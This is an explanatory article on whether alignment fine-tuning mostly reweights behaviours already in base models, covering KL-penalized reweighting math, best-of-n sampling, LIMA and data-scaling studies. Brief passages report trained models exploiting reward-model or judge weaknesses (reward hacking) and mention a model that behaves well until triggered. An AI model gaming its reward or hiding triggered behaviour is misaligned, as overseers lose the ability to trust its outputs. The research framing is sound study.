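# Does alignment fine-tuning mostly reweight behaviors already present in base models?

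## Base models, fine-tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT in two steps. They first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the first step supplies nearly all of the model's knowledge and ability, and the second mostly settles how the model presents them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis and gave it its standard wording in *LIMA*.

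### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model after the first step, pretraining, and before any of the second. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. To write text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation *y* of a text *x* is therefore a product of single steps:

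$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In that sense a base model is a distribution over everything that might follow *x*. Nothing in this setup marks *x* as a request. If *x* is a question, the likely continuations are whatever tends to follow such a question in documents, which may be an answer, another question, a set of multiple-choice options or a remark by the person who asked.

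OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a tuned version of its base model GPT-3, gives a well-known example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer but quite reasonable as a guess about the rest of the document, since the prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises.

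Newer base models still treat a prompt as text to continue rather than a request to answer. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, gave three of them a prompt that describes an overworked pre-med student called Clara and asks for a creative solution to her problem. Llama-3.1-8B continued with another question, about how Clara could decide what to do. Gemma-3-12B produced what look like grading instructions, with partial credit for good ideas. Qwen3-8B wrote half a sentence about enticing donors and stopped at a colon. When coding prompts ended with the mark that closes a code block, the models often produced no text, probably because that mark often comes at the end of a document in the pretraining data. Tuned models, by contrast, often responded to an unfinished sentence sent as a chat message by commenting on the scene or asking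 what the user wanted, instead of completing the sentence.

Base models also answer questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, write that a base model may repeat the question, make up extra questions, add context around the question, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. How often base models answer varies a great deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was in the form of an answer, whatever its quality. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when the prompt was just the question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was put in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a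 template, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developers included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data.

"Base model" is an imprecise category because a model that has never been fine-tuned may still have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text. Any comparison between a base model and a tuned one depends partly on how much of this text was in the base model's training data.

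### The stages of post-training

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and a tuned model is what comes out of it. The usual order has three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the responses the model should give, and trains the model to predict those responses token by token.
2. Preference training uses judgments, from people or from another model, about which of several responses to the same prompt is better.
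3. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the verdict of a program, for instance whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests.

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's rankings of responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Alignment fine-tuning, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and safe, consists of SFT and preference training. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about this part of training.

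OpenAI fine-tuned its 2022 system, InstructGPT, using only SFT and RLHF. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI's explanation, which anticipates the hypothesis, was that this process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI reasoned that the tuning had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

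That reasoning no longer holds up well. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, point out that post-training now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much text as all of GPT-3's pretraining. Its contents have changed too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, and only then SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses this post-training recipe without the reinforcement learning, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT examples include about 302,000 from a collection of chats and about 311,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers, so the same stage now trains both conversational behavior and mathematical reasoning. A 2026 result about "post-training"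 may therefore have little bearing on the light alignment fine-tuning that people had in mind in 2023. Nathan Lambert holds that base models determine most of a final model's potential, but *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that he thinks this view may fit lighter recipes better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning of frontier models.

### The hypothesis and why it matters

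Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that alignment can be a simple process in which "the model learns the style or format for interacting with users", and so exposes what it acquired in pretraining. Under their formal definition, which is a little stronger, knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is a part of the base model's distribution over texts. Of all the kinds of document that might continue a question, the tuned model should stick to the kind in which a helpful assistant replies.

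They reason that if the hypothesis is correct and alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model. They tested this corollary, rather than the hypothesis directly, by fine-tuning a LLaMA model on 1,000 examples.

The question matters for safety because developers train assistants partly on human approval. If that training only selects among behaviors the base model already has, the resulting assistant depends heavily on pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They therefore recommend, among other things, adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. If post-training can build new behavior, developers can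 do more to correct a bad starting point, but they also have more ways to introduce new faults.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People argue about the hypothesis as if it were a single statement. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, break it into three, which in slightly different words are:

- (a) the knowledge claim: a model's knowledge comes from pretraining;
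- (b) the style claim: fine-tuning changes style and format, and adds no capability;
- (c) the few-examples claim: a small number of examples brings a model's performance on a task to its ceiling.

Their version of the knowledge claim uses "entirely" where the LIMA definition uses "almost entirely". The difference matters because a single new fact learned in fine-tuning would refute their version but not LIMA's.

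Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on mathematics problems, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The claim that a few examples are enough therefore held for format but not for accuracy. Neither finding shows where the model's knowledge came from, since pretraining might have covered every relevant fact and rule and the model might still need thousands of examples before it applies them reliably.

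The style claim may also hold for one stage of post-training but not another. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small model, OLMo-2-1B, learned form from a minimal amount of SFT on form alone, and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

Conflating the claims leads to conclusions the evidence doesn't support. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. From this it plausibly infers that the model could already reason and only had to learn to write its reasoning out. It also concludes that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. This doesn't follow, because the success of a small dataset on one kind of task doesn't show what a very large dataset, or a long run of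 reinforcement learning, could add.

Hassid and colleagues have a direct counterexample to the general form of that conclusion. They took models with random weights and no pretraining, and fine-tuned them on large sets of worked solutions, with about 3.2 million question-answer pairs for mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Pretrained counterparts still scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher across the experiments. This training is very different from alignment fine-tuning, and the result doesn't show that fine-tuning works this way in a pretrained model. But it does show that a high score after fine-tuning doesn't prove the ability was there before.

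Critics and supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis disagree partly over vocabulary. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Critics assume that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best performance quickly, so they treat slow improvement as a refutation. Supporters point to how little data, or how small a change to the model, produces a competent assistant, which can be true even when improvement is slow.

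### Three tests for "already present"

The phrase "already present in the base model" also needs a definition, and experimenters have used at least three. A behavior may appear in ordinary sampling from the base model, only with a suitable prompt, or only after a very small amount of training.

The result of the sampling test depends on how many samples one draws. If a behavior has probability *p* in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, contrasts a solution that turns up once in five attempts with one that turns up once in 100,000. A thousand samples would reveal the rarer solution only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes roughly 300,000. Failing to find a behavior therefore never proves that its probability is zero, and Qu asks only whether successes are frequent enough to find with a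 feasible number of samples. Sampling can also make a model look more capable than it is, because when a task has few possible answers, a model that samples for long enough will hit the right one by luck.

Prompting can bring out behavior that plain sampling rarely shows, but the results depend heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of the problems in a standard mathematics test when given only the question, but none when the question was placed in the user-and-assistant template that had helped the Llama and DeepSeek models. Anyone who had tried only that template would have concluded that the model could not do mathematics. A long prompt with worked examples can also make a model seem more capable than it is, because the examples may supply part of the ability being tested.

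The small-training test has a similar weakness. A change can be small in the number of examples, the number of weights it alters or the information it carries, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled threshold for what counts as small. A small dataset can also teach a model new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues compiled 100 news events from after a model's knowledge cutoff, and almost everything in a list like that would be new to the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes this kind of teaching from elicitation, and the two are hard to tell apart from dataset size alone.

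All three tests also require a decision about what counts as the behavior. A model may carry out every step of a solution when asked for the steps one at a time, yet never produce the whole solution. Qu built such cases with synthetic tasks and three small language models. Some of the models performed each component reliably but failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution and so received no reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, they sampled a few complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The components were already present by any of the tests, but the complete solutions failed the sampling test at the number of samples that training allowed and became available only after some further training.

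## What it means to reweight a model's behavior

Preference training is, under one idealization, exactly a reweighting of the model it starts from. Developers want responses that score well under a reward, but they also want the model to stay near its starting point, since a model that chases reward freely can settle on a few odd responses that exploit errors in the reward model. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

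$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, which for now is the base model, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y*. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far π is from π₀. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π₀. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

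### The exponential formula

The best π has a closed form, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Since *r* equals β ln exp(*r*/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, *Z*(*x*), turns it into one:

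$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes β ln *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Training multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

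Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs. The base model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the optimum is the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. The size of the update depends on β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest, while a weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as close to certain truth. This reading fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, because a Bayesian update only moves probability among possibilities the prior already allows.

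A widely used method of preference training rests on the same formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

They assume that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term with *Z*(*x*), which would take a lot of computation to calculate, cancels in that difference. Developers can then fit the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

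### A worked example

Suppose a base model gives a helpful answer to some question with probability 0.02. The helpful answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. For rewards of this kind Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the new probability of success as

$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

where *p* is the old one. With β = 1 the helpful answer rises only to about 0.05. With β = 0.2 the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to about 0.75. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability is about 0.998. A behavior that users would have met once in fifty attempts becomes one they almost always get, and the model has learned no new answer. The KL divergence from the base model can't exceed −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, however small β becomes.

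The same β can change different models by very different amounts. In Dymetman's calculation, a model that starts at 50% success needs β = 0.45 to reach 90%, while one that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23.

The formula also fixes how any two responses compare:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the base model. Suppose the base model gives a blunt version of the helpful answer with probability 0.015 and a gentle version with probability 0.005. After training with β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.75 and 0.25, which is still three to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer version more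 likely relative to the common one. If the rewards differ, a weak penalty turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a slight bias in a reward model could determine which version the trained model gives.

A response with base probability 10⁻¹² needs a multiplier of 10¹² to become as likely as all other responses combined, which means *r*/β of about 28. Current training uses values of about this size. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. With a reward of 1, *r*/β is then 25, and the formula raises the response's probability from one in a trillion to about 7%. A run described in *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) uses β = 0.01, which makes the multiplier about 10⁴³ for the same reward.

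So the penalty at these settings hardly confines the model to its existing behavior. Training is limited instead by the need to sample responses. The optimum assumes that the reward of every possible response is known, but a real training run gets the reward of a response only by sampling it.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling makes that cost visible. A program draws *n* responses from the base model, scores each with the reward and returns the highest scorer. The weights never change, yet the procedure defines a new distribution over responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it out for the case where no two responses have the same reward:

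$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

*F*(*y*) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is π₀(*y* | *x*), so best-of-*n* can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most *n*. The exponential formula multiplies by exp(*r*/β), which can be extremely large, while raising the best-of-*n* limit by one requires another sample.

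So *n* must be on the order of 1/*p* to find a response with probability *p*. In the example with *p* = 0.02, 50 samples include at least one helpful answer about 64% of the time.

Best-of-*n* also stays fairly close to the base model as KL divergence measures distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers used it as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the right-hand side grows without limit as *n* increases. The bound is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that *n* draws rarely repeat one. In the running example with *n* = 50, the bound is 2.93 and the true value is 1.84.

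The bound grows with the logarithm of *n*, so a very large search can yield a modest KL divergence. The bound is 5.9 at *n* = 1,000 and only 26.6 at *n* = 1 trillion. The table compares the two kinds of reweighting.

| Base probability of the behavior | *r*/β that raises it to one half | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.9 | about 150 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | about 3,000 |
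| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | about 3 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | about 3 trillion |

Each step down the table adds a small amount to the middle column and multiplies the last column. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-*n* with reinforcement learning for image generators, notes that in the idealized case both methods produce only images the base model can already produce. This is true, but it doesn't establish how wide a range of images a base model can produce.

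### Every string has some probability

A language model can in principle produce any text. Its last step, the softmax function, exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, and an exponential is never zero. Every token therefore has a nonzero probability at every position, and so does every finite string. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a KL penalty rules out any response whose reference probability is exactly zero. No response has a reference probability of zero unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

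The main conceptual difficulty with the reweighting claim is defining "already present". If it means "has positive probability", every behavior is present in every base model and nothing could refute the claim. The formula behind direct preference optimization makes the problem worse. For any tuned model π, if we define the reward as β ln(π/π₀), then *Z* equals 1 and the optimum is π itself. So for some reward, any tuned model is an exact exponential reweighting of any base model, even one with random weights. In this weak sense, the competition solutions that Hassid and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning models without pretraining were "already present" in the models' random initial weights.

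The claim is informative only with a threshold for how likely a behavior must be to count as already present. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, define one for questions with checkable answers. They count a question as accessible if the probability that one sampled response is correct, under stated sampling settings, exceeds some ε. Reweighting in the strong sense then means that training makes accessible behaviors more or less common. If a behavior goes from below ε to above it, training has added something the model could not in practice produce before. The exponential formula can itself raise a behavior above ε, as with the response that rose from one in a trillion to 7%, so knowing that a training method follows the formula isn't enough to tell whether its results are new.

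The threshold has to apply to kinds of response rather than exact strings, because even an ordinary reply can have a tiny probability. A reply of 40 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻¹². Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all correct responses to a question. For a trait like politeness or honesty, someone has to decide which responses count as polite or honest before computing a probability, and a broader category will look more "present" than a narrow one.

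The right value of ε depends on who is sampling and how often. In the run from *Mind the Domain Gap*, the model had produced 419,840 responses after 410 steps, or only about 22 per prompt. If the model had not changed during those steps, a solution with probability 0.001 would have had about a 2% chance of appearing for a given prompt. Evaluators can draw more samples per prompt. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per question on mathematics tests, but a question with no success in 8,192 attempts may still have a success probability as high as 0.00037, at 95% confidence. Far more samples are drawn in deployment. An assistant that answers a hundred million requests a day would show a one-in-a-million behavior about a hundred times daily, so a threshold that suits a mathematics test is much too high for a dangerous behavior.

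Pass@k studies of reinforcement learning apply this kind of threshold by checking whether any of *k* sampled answers is correct. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use program length, which measures an amount of information rather than a number of samples.

### Where the formula stops describing training

The objective of SFT has no term that refers to the base model. SFT minimizes

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

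where *q* is the distribution of responses in the training data. The minimum is at π = *q*, whatever the base model was. The base model matters as the place where training starts, and in practice it matters a lot, since developers stop long before the model reproduces its data perfectly. But the objective pulls toward the data, and the data can come from anywhere.

SFT usually comes before preference training, which weakens the formula's bearing on the hypothesis. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as their reference π₀ whenever one is available, as is standard. So where the formula holds, it relates the preference-trained model to the SFT model but doesn't relate either one to the base model.

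How far SFT moves a model from its starting point depends on whose responses it uses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. At matched performance on the new task, SFT damaged the model's older abilities more, and the KL divergence from the starting model predicted the damage fairly well. They then built a small image classifier that had to name any digit of the right parity, so many sets of labels were equally correct. SFT on an arbitrary correct set moved the classifier a long way. SFT on the correct set nearest to the classifier's existing outputs preserved more of its older abilities than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. The choice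 between SFT and reinforcement learning therefore doesn't determine whether training adds behaviors or reweights existing ones. SFT on filtered samples from the model itself is close to pure reweighting, while SFT on the work of a much stronger model may not be.

Many reinforcement learning runs also leave the penalty out. The mathematics runs in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) set it to zero. *Olmo 3* calls removing it common practice, says this allows less restricted updates, and reports no resulting instability. According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty grows without bound as the reference probability of a token approaches zero, which discourages the unusual steps that might form new reasoning. The paper also reports that runs without the penalty gained more on a standard mathematics test. However, the penalty grows only logarithmically, and a small β keeps it small.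 In some settings the penalty makes little difference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge model providing the reward, and the trained models exploited the judge's weaknesses in much the same way at every weight.

Without the penalty, the formula no longer determines an optimum. Dymetman points out that if every correct answer earns 1, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety. The odds also stop being constant, because a response that is already likely turns up more often in the samples and so gets a larger share of each update. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this feedback loop as the rich getting richer. The blunt and gentle answers from the example would probably not stay at three to one.

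Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, and the models still moved less than under SFT. They attribute this to the model learning from its own samples, which keeps each update among responses it already gives with non-negligible probability. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, this kind of training converges to the fully successful distribution closest to the starting model.

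The remaining departure is that the derivation assumes training can set the probability of each response freely, which a network can't do because the same weights produce all of them. Dymetman illustrates the problem with a toy model that has three tokens and sequences of length three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it can't represent the ideal optimum. With 1/β = 5, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and with 1/β = 10, it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal optimum gives about half of its probability to the six correct sequences outside those three. Real language models are far more flexible, and Dymetman extends the result to them as a qualitative prediction, but even with the penalty in place, the trained model's distribution may be much narrower than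 π*.

Shared weights can also widen what a model does. The formula treats every prompt separately, so a reward on one prompt doesn't affect another. In a network, an update that makes a useful step more likely on one problem may make it more likely on thousands of others, including problems where the model has never sampled a correct answer. These changes compound because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the base model takes each correctly with probability 0.01. The full solution then has probability 10⁻⁶, and a training run that samples each problem a few dozen times will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.3, the probability of the full solution rises to 0.027, or about one in 37 attempts. That is often enough to earn the reward that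 some of Qu's models missed at first.

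## Fine-tuning on a thousand examples, and what more data adds

The earliest evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from fine-tuning pretrained models on only a few hundred or a thousand examples and scoring their answers. If a model scores well, pretraining probably supplied most of the ability, because so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. The strength of this argument depends on what the score measures and on what training the model had received before the experiment.

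### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to share a single style, that of a helpful assistant.

| Source of the examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites), science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 |
| wikiHow how-to articles | 200 |
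| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers themselves | 200 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 |

The selection rules were partly about style. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any that used the first person or referred to other answers. In the examples they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it. After training, they chose among saved versions of the model by hand, using 50 development prompts, because the usual measure, how well a model predicts held-out text, got worse as the responses got better.

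The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts. They took 70 from Reddit, and a second group of the researchers wrote the other 230, though the two groups had talked enough to share some assumptions. Crowd workers saw two responses to each prompt, one from LIMA and one from another model, and either chose the better one or said neither was significantly better. The other models were Alpaca 65B (the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples), OpenAI's DaVinci003 (tuned with RLHF) and three commercial assistants as they were in April 2023.

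| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues add ties to wins to get the figures people usually quote. LIMA's answers were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. They also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found half excellent and six failures.

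The comparison with Alpaca is the best controlled because both models started from LLaMA 65B. Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples, so the result shows that a small, carefully made dataset can beat a large, automatically generated one. But the study didn't compare against an untuned model, so it doesn't show how well LLaMA could have done with just a good prompt. Lin and colleagues studied that question soon afterwards.

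To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. They generally used 2,000 examples because training the small model on 1,000 was less stable.

- **Diversity.** Stack Exchange data gave better results than wikiHow data, in which every prompt is a "how to" question.
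- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange data beat unfiltered data by half a point.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the filtered data up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

LIMA's most direct support for the claim that a few examples are enough is that scores stayed flat as training examples were added. But ChatGPT graded the responses, and its instructions didn't mention whether a response was true. A response could move from 5 to 6 just by being better organized, for instance with headings and bullet points. A model that gave more accurate answers in the same layout might not have scored higher.

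Two smaller experiments are more persuasive. LIMA's training data had no conversations longer than one exchange, and in six of ten live conversations the model stopped following the user's requests within three turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In the other experiment, six examples with formatting requirements taught the model to handle quite different requirements, such as a marketing plan with specified parts. Thirty dialogues can't plausibly teach a model how conversation works, so LLaMA must have learned most of that in pretraining. However, the samples were small, and the researchers graded these responses themselves.

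LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, paired with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. When a user planned to quiet a neighbor's dog by slipping something into its food, and wanted this to look natural, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and described how to give it. Thirteen examples were apparently enough to teach LIMA how to refuse, but not enough for it to recognize reliably when it should.

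### What the judges rewarded

An early forum post, *MetaAI*, criticized LIMA mainly for its measurements. Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks, so nobody could tell whether LIMA's answers were correct or its code worked. They also counted ties as successes, which made the model look better. The post estimates that judges forced to choose would have picked LIMA over GPT-4 only 29% of the time, and over DaVinci003 54% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also didn't give the 30 sensitive prompts to any other model, so there was no comparison for the 80% figure.

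Some readers replied that this was too harsh. One pointed out that GPT-4 was the best model available, which made it a very demanding comparison, and that benchmark questions can leak into training data. Another noted that alignment training doesn't usually raise scores on tests of general knowledge. This is true, but it's also a reason to have run such a test, which the study didn't do. If the hypothesis is right, LIMA and LLaMA should score about the same.

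According to the post, a small set of good examples also can't rule out a model that behaves well until something triggers it to stop. The hypothesis is that a small set should tune a model "sufficiently", a word Zhou and colleagues leave undefined. As noted in another reply, this doesn't imply that bad responses will be eliminated. An 80% rate of safe responses may be sufficient for a demonstration but far too low for a product.

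Raghavendra and colleagues later measured how far preference can diverge from accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a base model, on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples from each of two tasks. The tasks were GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and SubQA, whose test questions require two facts in sequence, such as who played a character in a film and what government post that actress held. GPT-4o then compared the responses, using the same instructions as LIMA's judges.

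| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the GPT-4o judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often. The judge probably marked the task-trained model down for the terse layout it had learned from the dataset, with sub-questions, asterisks and a row of hash signs before the final number. Layout may also explain some of the accuracy gap, since the task examples taught the exact format of the benchmark's answers. On SubQA, where the training responses read more like ordinary explanations, the judge favored the more accurate model.

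So preference judgments aren't always misleading, but they reflect both correctness and presentation, in proportions that vary by task. The judge here was a model, and human judges might have checked the arithmetic. Still, LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 is weak evidence about the two models' relative ability. It better supports the claim about style, since a thousand examples were enough to produce answers whose style people liked on prompts about advice, planning and fiction, where style matters a lot.

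### How accuracy grows with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of data. They took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on growing sets of examples for mathematics, two-step questions, coding and instruction following. Accuracy *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

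Ten times as much data multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, so a large *b* means a flat curve. The fitted values for Llama-3 8B imply the following.

| Task and training data | *b* | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | score × 1.35 |
| Two-step questions | 7.77 | score × 1.34 |
| Instruction following, demanding prompts | 11.90 | score × 1.21 |
| Instruction following, simple prompts | 21.12 | score × 1.12 |
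| Coding | 23.43 | score × 1.10 |

For mathematics *a* is 19.47, so the curve gives scores of about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the full training set. Training on a thousand examples clearly leaves room for improvement in mathematics, but much less in coding. The curves also depend on the model. For Mistral 7B, ten times the mathematics data multiplies the score by 1.59.

The formula applies only over a limited range, since it predicts that Llama-3 8B would reach a perfect mathematics score at around 280,000 examples and exceed 100% after that. Raghavendra and colleagues also made three passes over every dataset, so models given more examples trained for longer. Given their batch sizes, the smallest mathematics runs had about 150 weight updates and the largest about 1,400. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than from the added examples.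 Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains, since scores on a newly written set of similar problems followed the same trend.

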